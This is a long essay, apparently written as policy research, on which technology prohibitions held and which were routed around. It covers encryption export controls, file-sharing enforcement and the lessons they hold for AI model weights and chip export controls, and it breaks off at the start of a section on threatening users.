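# Which technology prohibitions held and which were routed around, with lessons for AI model weights

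## What it means for a technology prohibition to hold

A technology prohibition is a legal or technical rule meant to stop some people from getting, making, sharing or using a technology. Governments have imposed such rules on enriched uranium, rocket parts, encryption software, foreign websites and files for 3D-printing guns. Companies impose them too, for instance by locking a film so that it plays only on approved devices. A few of these rules have been in force for more than half a century, while the authorities gave up others after some years.

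This history now matters to AI policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and governments are debating whether developers should remain free to publish finished models for anyone to copy. People on each side cite precedents. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Opponents of controls usually cite encryption. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), people tend to conclude from that case that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy almost for free. Neither precedent can carry much weight until it is clear what counts as success.

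### Five outcomes

A prohibition holds when far fewer of the people it targets get the technology, or they get it much later, than they would without the rule. They have routed around it when they reach the same end through another supplier, route or method with little extra expense or effort. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition suits the study of accidents, but it is a poor test of a prohibition because nearly every long-standing prohibition has been breached.

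A technology prohibition can have five outcomes. The one authorities most want is prevention, in which the targets never get the technology. In practice, prevention is hard to distinguish from a delay that has not ended yet.

Some prohibitions are meant only to delay a technology. Vermeer distinguishes bans, which lawmakers presume to be permanent, from moratoria, which they intend to lift. In the 1970s geneticists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general case for delay, arguing that even if people will eventually develop every dangerous technology, it matters whether the defences arrive first.

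A third possibility is that the targets can still get the technology, but only with more money, effort or risk, and some of them decide it isn't worth the trouble. The fourth is displacement, in which the targets switch to another source. The last is that the prohibition has no effect.

Displacement has the worst reputation of the five, perhaps undeservedly. Critics of drug enforcement speak of a "balloon effect", in which suppressing the trade in one country moves it to another without shrinking it. Windle and Farrell (2012) argue in *Popping the Balloon Effect* that moving is hard for traffickers. Traffickers had reasons for choosing their first location, and those forced to leave it must find new contacts, routes and methods. Some give up, others carry on at a lower level, and the rest bear the expense of moving. Enforcement on one route can also deter trafficking on others, if traffickers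 conclude that those are exposed too. Windle and Farrell rely mostly on theory and illustrative cases, so they show that displacement can hinder traffickers but don't measure how much it usually does. How much displacement hinders people depends largely on how easily they can find another source. A smuggler may need months to set up a new route, while someone looking for a pirated film may need only another web search.

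### Compared with what, and for whom

All five outcomes are claims about the difference a rule made, so each needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. American alcohol Prohibition (1920–1933) shows why this is difficult. Because there were few legal sales to count, Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated drinking from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. They found that it first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70%. Compared with the years before the ban, Prohibition still appears to have cut drinking by about a third in its later years. But the same estimates put drinking just after repeal at virtually the same level as in Prohibition's last years, and by that comparison the law had almost no effect by the end.

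Neither baseline isolates the law's effect, because incomes and tastes changed between 1920 and 1933 for unrelated reasons, and drinking just after repeal may still have reflected thirteen years of closed saloons and lost habits. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition may even have increased drinking. He suggests that demand for alcohol may respond little to price, that the ban may have made drink more attractive, or that bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices barely rose. The data gave some support to the last explanation.

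People also tend to remember failures of restraint more than successes. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that failed arms control leaves visible weapons behind, whereas a technology that nobody built gets little mention. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That is a reason to be less pessimistic about restraint in general, but it does not show that prohibitions were responsible. Governments also drop projects that are too expensive or seem unlikely to work, and Maas concedes that the motives are hard to separate. In one of his examples, investors in England avoided the mechanised sawmill for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

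A verdict on whether a prohibition held must also specify whom it was meant to stop. Ordinary users will put up with very little friction, meaning added cost, delay or inconvenience that discourages use without making it impossible. A determined individual will take the time to learn a way around the rule. An organised group can divide the work and pay for expertise, and a state can often build the technology itself. The same rule may stop ordinary users, delay a determined individual and have no effect on groups or states. Some apparent disagreements about history disappear once the target is clear. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that American export controls on encryption failed, while Vermeer thinks it very likely that they limited its spread around the world, although motivated users still got it. Both can be right if the first judgement is about hostile governments and the second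 is about everyone else.

### Leakage tolerance

A prohibition's leakage tolerance is the number of people who can evade it before it stops serving its purpose, and it varies enormously from one technology to another. Suppose 1,000 people want something forbidden and the rule stops 99% of them, leaving 10. If they wanted to copy an album without paying, the record company has lost at most ten sales and can call the rule a success. If they wanted a weapon with which one person could kill thousands, a rule with the same success rate has failed, because the ten who evaded it could kill tens of thousands of people.

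If *N* people try to break a prohibition, it stops a share *s* of them, and each success does harm *h*, the expected harm is *N*(1 − *s*)*h*. When *h* is small, a moderate *s* is enough. When even one success is intolerable, the relevant measure is the chance that everyone fails. If 1,000 people try and each independently has a 99% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To reduce the risk of even one success to 1%, the prohibition would have to stop each person with a probability of about 99.999%.

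Bostrom reaches the same point through two thought experiments in which five semi-skilled people can make a weapon with a year's work. In the first, the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. In the second, it is a biological agent that could kill billions after one release, and civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The weapons are equally hard to make and differ only in the harm a single success causes. Bostrom calls people who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, though the figure is a guess and few of them would have the necessary skills.

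The example of the 1,000 also assumes that the ten who get through don't share what they obtained. Someone who steals a few kilograms of plutonium has only those few kilograms, but someone who obtains a file can post it online, where the other 990 can download it without any particular skill. For anything people can copy, the date of the first leak may matter more than the percentage of people stopped.

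### Suppliers, users and borders

Enforcement can target supply or demand. Supply-side enforcement targets the makers, sellers and websites that provide the technology, and intermediaries such as internet providers and payment companies. Demand-side enforcement targets the people who want it, and can include warnings, fines or prosecution. A cheap legal alternative also reduces demand. Copyright owners have sued both song-swapping services such as Napster and the people who used them.

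The choice between threatening punishment and controlling supply depends partly on how much leakage is tolerable. Threats work only on people who fear punishment, which is enough when a prohibition can tolerate many violations. When it can tolerate almost none, the few people who are not deterred decide whether it holds. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, might reduce the risk from a technology of easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number helps only if the number needed to cause a catastrophe falls between the old total and the new one, and nobody knows whether it would take one person or many thousands. This is an argument for controlling the supply of the most destructive technologies, if there is a supply to control.

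Rules also differ in whom they bind. A domestic ban applies to people inside the country that passes it. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreign places or persons, and it commonly leaves people at home free to own and use the same thing. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how states have often used such controls to limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction and of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. American law also treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a process to a foreign colleague at the next desk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this concept, known as "deemed exports", as a precedent for its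 own proposals. An export control cannot by itself stop a foreign company from making an equivalent product. Such supply from outside the controlling state's reach is called foreign availability.

### Model weights and compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, says that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the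 finished model, called inference, means passing a new question through the existing weights, which takes far fewer chips for any one user. Both training and inference need computing power, or "compute". Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it.

Developers can keep a model's weights secret, or "closed", and still sell access to it. Customers then use the model through an app or a programming interface while it runs on machines the developer controls, which is called hosted access. This lets the developer watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but the developer usually withholds the training code and data and may attach licence conditions. Publishing the weights lets researchers examine the model, small companies adapt it,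 and hospitals run it without sending patient records elsewhere. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, users can also strip out the safeguards and work where nobody monitors them. Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy.

According to the OECD's *AI openness* (2025), open-weight models made up more than half of commercially available foundation models, the large general-purpose kind, in 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the best of them trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. So the counterfactual matters for model weights too. Policymakers discuss it as "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a release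 adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The OECD warns that if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody judged as a whole.

Compute raises different problems because chips are physical objects that must be manufactured and shipped, and they can't be copied like files. American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Some proposals would extend them to cloud services, which let customers rent the same computing power without owning chips. Earlier technology prohibitions also ranged from pure information to heavy machinery.

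| Case | Forbidden act | Main targets | Authority | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Exporting strong encryption without a licence | Foreign users and governments | US government | 1970s to about 2000 |
| File-sharing | Sharing songs and films without permission | Sharing services and their users | Copyright owners, courts and governments | Since 1999, when record companies sued Napster |
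| Digital rights management | Breaking the locks on copyrighted media | Buyers and makers of unlocking tools | Media companies, with the backing of US law | Since 1998 (US statute) |
| Internet censorship | Reaching forbidden websites | People inside the country | National governments, notably China's | Since the late 1990s in China |
| Nuclear weapons | Acquiring the weapons or the means to make them | States without them, and non-state groups | US government, later the members of the non-proliferation treaty | Since 1946 (US law) and 1968 (treaty) |
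| Missile technology | Supplying long-range missiles and key parts | States seeking such missiles | Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 |
| Cold War technology | Selling strategic goods and know-how | The Soviet bloc | The United States and its allies, through a committee called CoCom | 1949 to 1994 |
| 3D-printed guns | Posting gun files online without an export licence | Publishers of the files, and foreign downloaders | US State Department, later the US Commerce Department | Since 2013 |
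| AI chips | Exporting advanced chips and chipmaking tools without a licence | Buyers in China | US Commerce Department | Since October 2022 |

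## Cryptography export controls: stopping publication versus slowing use

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government used export rules to limit who could have strong encryption. The rules didn't stop the software from spreading, which is why opponents of controls often cite the case. They were more successful at limiting how many people encrypted their messages, which was the government's main concern.

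Diffie and Landau (2005) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government failed to control research and publication but sharply reduced the use of encryption abroad and at home. Diffie helped invent modern cryptography and testified to Congress against the government's plans for it, so he was unlikely to be biased in the policy's favor.

### Publication and use

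Until the 1970s, almost all customers for encryption were armed forces and governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had developed, to protect its unclassified data. Papers, books and conferences on cryptography followed.

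The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the kind of power over cryptography research that the government claimed over atomic research, where new findings were secret from the moment they were made. It hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for its opinion.

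Export law gave the government a better way to slow the use of encryption. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and firms that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer would be. The department could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, and the government made no serious effort to get one.

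Diffie and Landau explain how export controls also weakened the encryption sold to Americans. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Security also has to be designed into a system from the start, because it works badly when added later. A firm that wanted to offer strong encryption at home therefore had to build and maintain two versions that could work with each other, and selling the better one at home showed foreign customers that they were getting second best. Companies would have accepted the expense if enough Americans had demanded security, but few did, so many firms sold the weaker version everywhere.

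Companies could try to avoid the controls by exporting a program without encryption but with an interface that let foreign buyers add encryption bought locally. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had ordered, the State Department and the NSA asserted control over those programs too, although the regulations did not mention them. Officials were more lenient with banks and the foreign branches of American companies, which could generally get strong encryption for their own use. This probably reduced opposition from some of the customers who would have complained loudest.

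### Forty bits

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using approved methods and keys of at most 40 bits would get quick export approval. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and someone without the key can try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, the length DES used, takes 2¹⁶ or 65,536 times as long to find.

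In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer. At about 830,000 keys a second, the machine would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

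The NSA had a reason to resist longer keys for so long, even though most people were not encrypting anything. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, sorting it would have become far harder, however easily the agency could break any single message. When very few people encrypt, encryption also marks a message as interesting. The policy could therefore tolerate a lot of leakage, since thousands of enthusiasts could have unbreakable encryption without much harm to the NSA's work, provided everybody else kept sending readable messages.

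### PGP and Clipper

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He offered it only to Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. While the case was open, MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not try to stop the book's publication.

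The prohibition failed almost at once to keep PGP from foreigners. But Jarvis and Martin interviewed officials, company executives and activists from the period for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and found that PGP remained a niche product in the 1990s because it was so hard to use. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against the controls, recalled that only technical experts could manage it. The first leak of a file matters less when most people can't or won't use it.

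The government also promoted a form of encryption that its investigators could decrypt. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones with an 80-bit cipher stronger than most commercial ones. Under key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators who had legal authority. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of them to set the market standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could disable investigators' access while keeping the strong encryption.

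Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the chip's death blow. The idea behind the chip lasted at least three more years as "key recovery", a plan for private firms to hold the spare keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration had no limits on domestic use to bargain with, so it offered easy export approval to companies that built key recovery into their products. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop it, some mainly to avoid a flat refusal.

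### Code as speech

Three lawsuits tested whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption code. The engineer Phil Karn asked to export Bruce Schneier's cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but refused the disk. A federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's case in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the judge held that the government was regulating the disk because it made encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets, regardless of the ideas the code expressed.

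Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data has changed, and had written a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. A California judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed no appeal to a judge. The dissenting judge wrote that the great majority of people use such code to protect their communications and only a few to express ideas.

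Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs online, lost in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000. The appeals court held that the constitution protects source code, but left open whether national security could still justify requiring a license to export it. Publishers of gun files and AI model weights have since made the same argument. The precedent is limited, because the court in Bernstein's case withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, and the government had already relaxed the rules by the time Junger won.

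### The retreat

The government relaxed its controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved export licensing for non-military encryption, along with the licensing staff, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally has to consider foreign availability, but the new policy exempted encryption from that requirement. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition. A year later it announced that it would largely stop restricting exports by key length, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a single review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. People who posted open-source code only had to notify the government.

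Even then, the United States restricted sales of non-retail products to foreign governments, as well as equipment for protecting large communications networks, which were the main targets of American interception.

Jarvis and Martin think industry did most to end key escrow. Companies led by Microsoft argued that foreigners would never buy products to which the US government held a key, and most of the eleven people interviewed considered this decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, said policy papers never treated the court cases as important and that PGP was "background noise". Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and called the court rulings the main cause.

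These interviews rely on memories more than twenty years old, and they concern key escrow, which the administration gave up around the end of 1997. The limits on key length lasted two more years, and by then the pressures had changed. An appeals court had ruled for Bernstein, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Diffie and Landau believe the administration changed the rules itself to avoid losing control through a new law. The change also gave it grounds to ask the court to drop Bernstein's case before it could reach the Supreme Court. Vice President Gore, who announced the new policy, was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. Industry probably defeated key escrow, but Congress and the courts probably had more influence on ending the key-length limits than the people interviewed suggest.

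Open-source software was also weakening the controls. They had worked because most users depended on a few American software companies, which formed a choke point. Open-source software has no single manufacturer to license. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could add it far more easily than they could to a commercial product with secret code.

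The United States also could not get other governments to maintain their controls. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War export committee CoCom, to relax controls on mass-market encryption only for keys of up to 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led system for intercepting commercial communications, and European governments decided that they needed strong encryption to protect communications from the United States. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on trade in encryption among its members and with close partners.

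Industry's best-known evidence was a count of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999), a George Washington University survey, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group lobbying against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, a security company. These ties help explain why the survey counted products rather than users, though they are no reason to doubt the count.

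*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Very few of the products from 1999 had survived, and both surveys gave only minimum figures, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 means little. After the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, projects in France, Germany and Tanzania continued developing versions of it.

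Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad. A count of products can't show that without an estimate of how many there would have been otherwise, and it doesn't measure how many people used them. Their own later survey concludes that a law weakening American products would mostly affect people who don't care enough about surveillance to switch, while capable criminals would easily find something else. Such a law would work for an agency trying to keep most of the world's traffic readable, even though it would fail police pursuing those criminals.

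### Gains and costs

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Users evidently had to seek out most of the foreign alternatives. The council thought the controls did not slow the use of cryptography by major powers, which designed their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that was practically unbreakable.

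It was less sure how much of the low use abroad was due to the rules, since few Americans used encryption either. If Diffie and Landau are right that the controls also held back use at home, low American use is poor evidence that people simply weren't interested. Weak demand and the export rules reinforced each other, and nobody has measured their separate effects.

Diffie and Landau credit the policy with forty successful years out of fifty. That is generous, because for about half of those fifty years there were hardly any civilian buyers to stop. The policy faced a harder test from the late 1970s, which became serious only as personal computers and the internet spread. The controls limited ordinary foreign buyers of American software to 40-bit keys from 1992 until the concessions of 1996 to 1998, and then usually to 56-bit keys until 2000. They probably delayed everyday use of strong encryption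 by several years among people who used whatever came with their software, but they did little to stop anyone determined to find an alternative.

The controls cost American companies some sales. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of the controls less than two years later. The German company Brokat is stronger evidence. Hoffman and colleagues report that it entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and that by 1998 it had half the European market. The rules also discouraged harmless uses. Most sites offering Kerberos, a program that verifies computer users' identities, removed all its cryptographic code for fear of breaking the law, which made it less useful for that purpose.

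The most lasting damage came from building two strengths of encryption into the same systems. In the 1990s the designers of SSL, the protocol that secured web connections, included weak "export-grade" options so that American and foreign software could communicate. Many websites still accepted those options fifteen years after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could request an export-grade connection from the site, and bugs in many browsers made them accept the weak 512-bit key that the site sent back. (This type of key needs to be much longer than a DES key for the same security.) Adrian puts the price of breaking such a key at about $100 in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. After breaking it, the attacker could read or alter the traffic between the browser and the site.

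Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak keys, as did 9.6% of the million most popular domains. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, listed the websites of the NSA and the White House and the FBI's page for public tips among the vulnerable sites. Administrators reduced the 36.7% share to 6.5% within a week and to 1.8% within about a year.

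Two months after FREAK, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on encryption keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so all modern browsers were vulnerable. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular domains and 3.4% of sites with trusted certificates. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depended only on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. A week of computation was therefore enough to attack about 80% of the servers that accepted weak export-grade keys, after which each connection took less than a minute to break.

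These percentages count servers that were open to attack, not actual attacks. The export rules were only partly to blame, because browser makers had introduced bugs and administrators had left obsolete options switched on. But Adrian notes that the designers drafted the relevant version of SSL while Bernstein's case was still in court, and argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules by then.

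## File-sharing enforcement: how fast a removed source is replaced

The American encryption rules slowed ordinary users because most got their software from a few companies. Record companies had an even easier target in 1999, when a single firm, Napster, ran the first popular song-swapping service. They beat it in court within two years, but people moved to services that were harder to shut down. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reports that revenue from recorded music fell by half in the decade after Napster appeared. Most research finds that piracy significantly reduced sales of music and films.

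### From Napster to link sites

Napster's servers listed which user had which song. People searched the list, then copied the file directly from another user's computer. In February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster could be liable for its users' infringement, and that July the company shut down its network. The songs were still on millions of computers, but without the servers, users could no longer search for them through Napster.

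Grokster, which appeared the same year, had no central list of files. Its software made some users' computers keep small indexes and pass searches to one another, so searches would have continued even if the company had closed. Film and music companies sued Grokster for distributing the software and lost in two courts. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in their favor, holding that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement. Grokster closed within months. The company behind LimeWire, a similar program, lost on the same ground in 2010.

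By then many people were using BitTorrent, which cuts a file into pieces and has everyone downloading it also upload the pieces they already have. BitTorrent has no search function of its own, so users find films through websites such as The Pirate Bay, which list the small "torrent" files that tell the software where to look. Copyright owners therefore pursued the websites. They also pursued users, because anyone who joins a download can see the internet addresses of the other participants.

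File hosts, also called cyberlockers, removed that exposure. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) describes the system. Someone uploads a film to a file host and posts the link on a separate link site, which sorts the links and adds ratings. Viewers stream the film without uploading anything. Both sites earn money from advertising, and the host sometimes pays the uploader a share. In a 2011 survey of Germans who watched unlicensed films and series, 80% mainly used file hosts and link sites, and only 2% mainly used BitTorrent.

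Each new design left out the part that copyright owners had just learned to attack. Lawsuits were one reason for these changes, and faster connections, which made streaming practical, were another.

### Replacement time

Removing a source hurts its users only until they have an equivalent one. If a source lasts *L* days before the authorities remove it, and the replacement time is *R* days, users have access for a fraction *L*/(*L* + *R*) of the time. A site that lasts 90 days and returns in 2 is available 98% of the time (90 days out of 92). If it takes 180 days to return, it is available a third of the time (90 days out of 270).

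The authorities also achieve more with each removal when a site takes longer to return. If the site returns in two days, they must remove it about four times a year, and it is offline for a total of eight days. If it takes 180 days to return, they remove it once or twice a year, and it is offline for about 243 days. To keep the site that returns in two days offline for as long, they would have to remove each new version after a single day.

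This arithmetic assumes that users have only one source. Kino.to, a German link site, offered about ten alternative links for each film. If each link worked only a third of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be dead (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of the time, so a viewer could still find the film 98% of the time. When there are many sources, slow replacement does little to limit access unless the authorities can remove most of them together.

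### Two shutdowns

German police seized kino.to on 8 June 2011 and arrested its operators. Until then, the site had received 79% of visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany. Aguiar and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout that year and compared them with 5,000 people in each of France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used the site.

After a police raid closed kino.to, its former users reduced their visits to pirate sites by 27%, much less than the site's market share would suggest. For Germans as a whole the reduction was 4.5%, and the researchers found no overall increase in legal viewing. Most of the decline came in the first five weeks. A rival, movie2k.to, had about 55% of the market during the first month, and then a successor, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20%. By the eighth week, movie2k.to, kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller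 sites each had about a third of the market. The police would then have needed several raids to achieve the same effect.

Kino.to's successor took four weeks to appear, but few users had to wait that long for another pirate site. About 43% had already visited others, and the rest could read about them in the news. Germans who had never used kino.to but read about the raid increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mainly if the article named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. That estimate is based on only 100 people, who may already have been more curious about piracy than others.

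The American authorities' shutdown of Megaupload in January 2012 had more effect. Megaupload hosted more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and when it closed, links to its files on other sites stopped working. Anyone hoping to replace it had to collect and upload the files again, whereas kino.to's successors needed only a new list of links. A study cited in a review by Danaher and colleagues found that the shutdown raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. Another study found that box-office revenue rose for big films but fell for small ones, perhaps because small films had benefited from pirates' recommendations.

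Fear probably contributed to these results. Aguiar and colleagues note that within days of the Megaupload raid, two rival hosts, Filesonic and Fileserve, let people download only files they had uploaded themselves, and many others followed. The raid therefore removed more of the supply than Megaupload's own files. But new file hosts also began to appear more often afterwards.

### Blocking one site or many

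Courts can also order internet providers to block a site. The site stays online, and people can still reach it at a new address or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of British court orders, which required six providers with 98% of the market to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 video sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014.

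The blocks applied to nearly everyone in Britain, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, assuming that the two groups' habits would otherwise have changed in parallel. They had records of 24,620 individuals for 2014, but for 2012 and 2013 the tracking company gave them only averages for ten groups of users.

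Each round of blocking reduced visits to the blocked sites by roughly 80% or more. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12. Few of them can have been reaching the site through a VPN, because the tracking software ran on their own computers and could detect such visits. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 a month to 103, replacing only about a tenth of the visits they had lost. Some may have used copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers did not track, and others may have downloaded less. Any increase in their use of paid services disappeared after a month.

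The later rounds of blocking did send people to paid services. Users of the blocked sites visited paid streaming sites 8% more after the 2013 blocks and 7% to 12% more after the 2014 blocks. The 2014 increase was only about one extra visit per person every four to six months, because these people visited paid sites just two or three times a month. The records end three months after each round, so they don't show whether the increases lasted.

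Danaher and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They argue that an action works if it removes the files themselves or closes many routes to them at once. Most users of a single blocked site already know another, but when a court blocks dozens, they have to find a new site, learn to use it and trust it not to infect their computers, and some decide that paying is easier. The researchers also considered whether the larger blocks worked by frightening people. Fear should have reduced visits to both unblocked file hosts and unblocked torrent sites, but in 2013 only visits to the file hosts fell. Some of the blocked sites had linked to films on file hosts, so blocking them made those films harder to find.

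Members of the same research group later applied the method to India and Brazil. The table combines the earlier cases with these results, as given in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

| Action | Files removed? | Sites targeted | Change in legal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kino.to shutdown, 2011 | No | 1 | None found overall |
| Megaupload shutdown, 2012 | Yes | 1 | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
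| British block, 2012 | No | 1 | No lasting change |
| British blocks, 2013 | No | 19 | Paid streaming visits up 8% |
| British blocks, 2014 | No | 53 | Paid streaming visits up 7–12% |
| Indian blocks, 2019 | No | 380 | Legal site visits up 8.1% |
| Indian blocks, 2020 | No | 173 | Legal site visits up 3.1% |
| Brazilian blocks, 2021 | No | 174 | Paid streaming visits up 5.2% |

The cases fit the explanation, but the evidence that removing files matters is stronger than the evidence on the number of sites. Legal sales rose after Megaupload closed, even though paid streaming was still young, which suggests that removing the files matters. The effect of the number of sites is harder to judge because paid streaming improved over the same years. Netflix arrived in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and did not reach Germany until 2014. People who lost a pirate site in 2013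 had a better legal alternative than those who lost one in 2011. Blocking 380 sites also had no more effect than blocking 19, and in Brazil people visited unblocked pirate sites more often after the blocks, so those sites can't have been very hard to find.

It is also unclear whether the gains last. TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites in which pirates went back to piracy. Most of the favourable evidence comes from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has received several million dollars from the Motion Picture Association, the main lobby for site blocking. The researchers say the association has no control over their work, and they published the unfavourable result on blocking The Pirate Bay.

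### Threatening users

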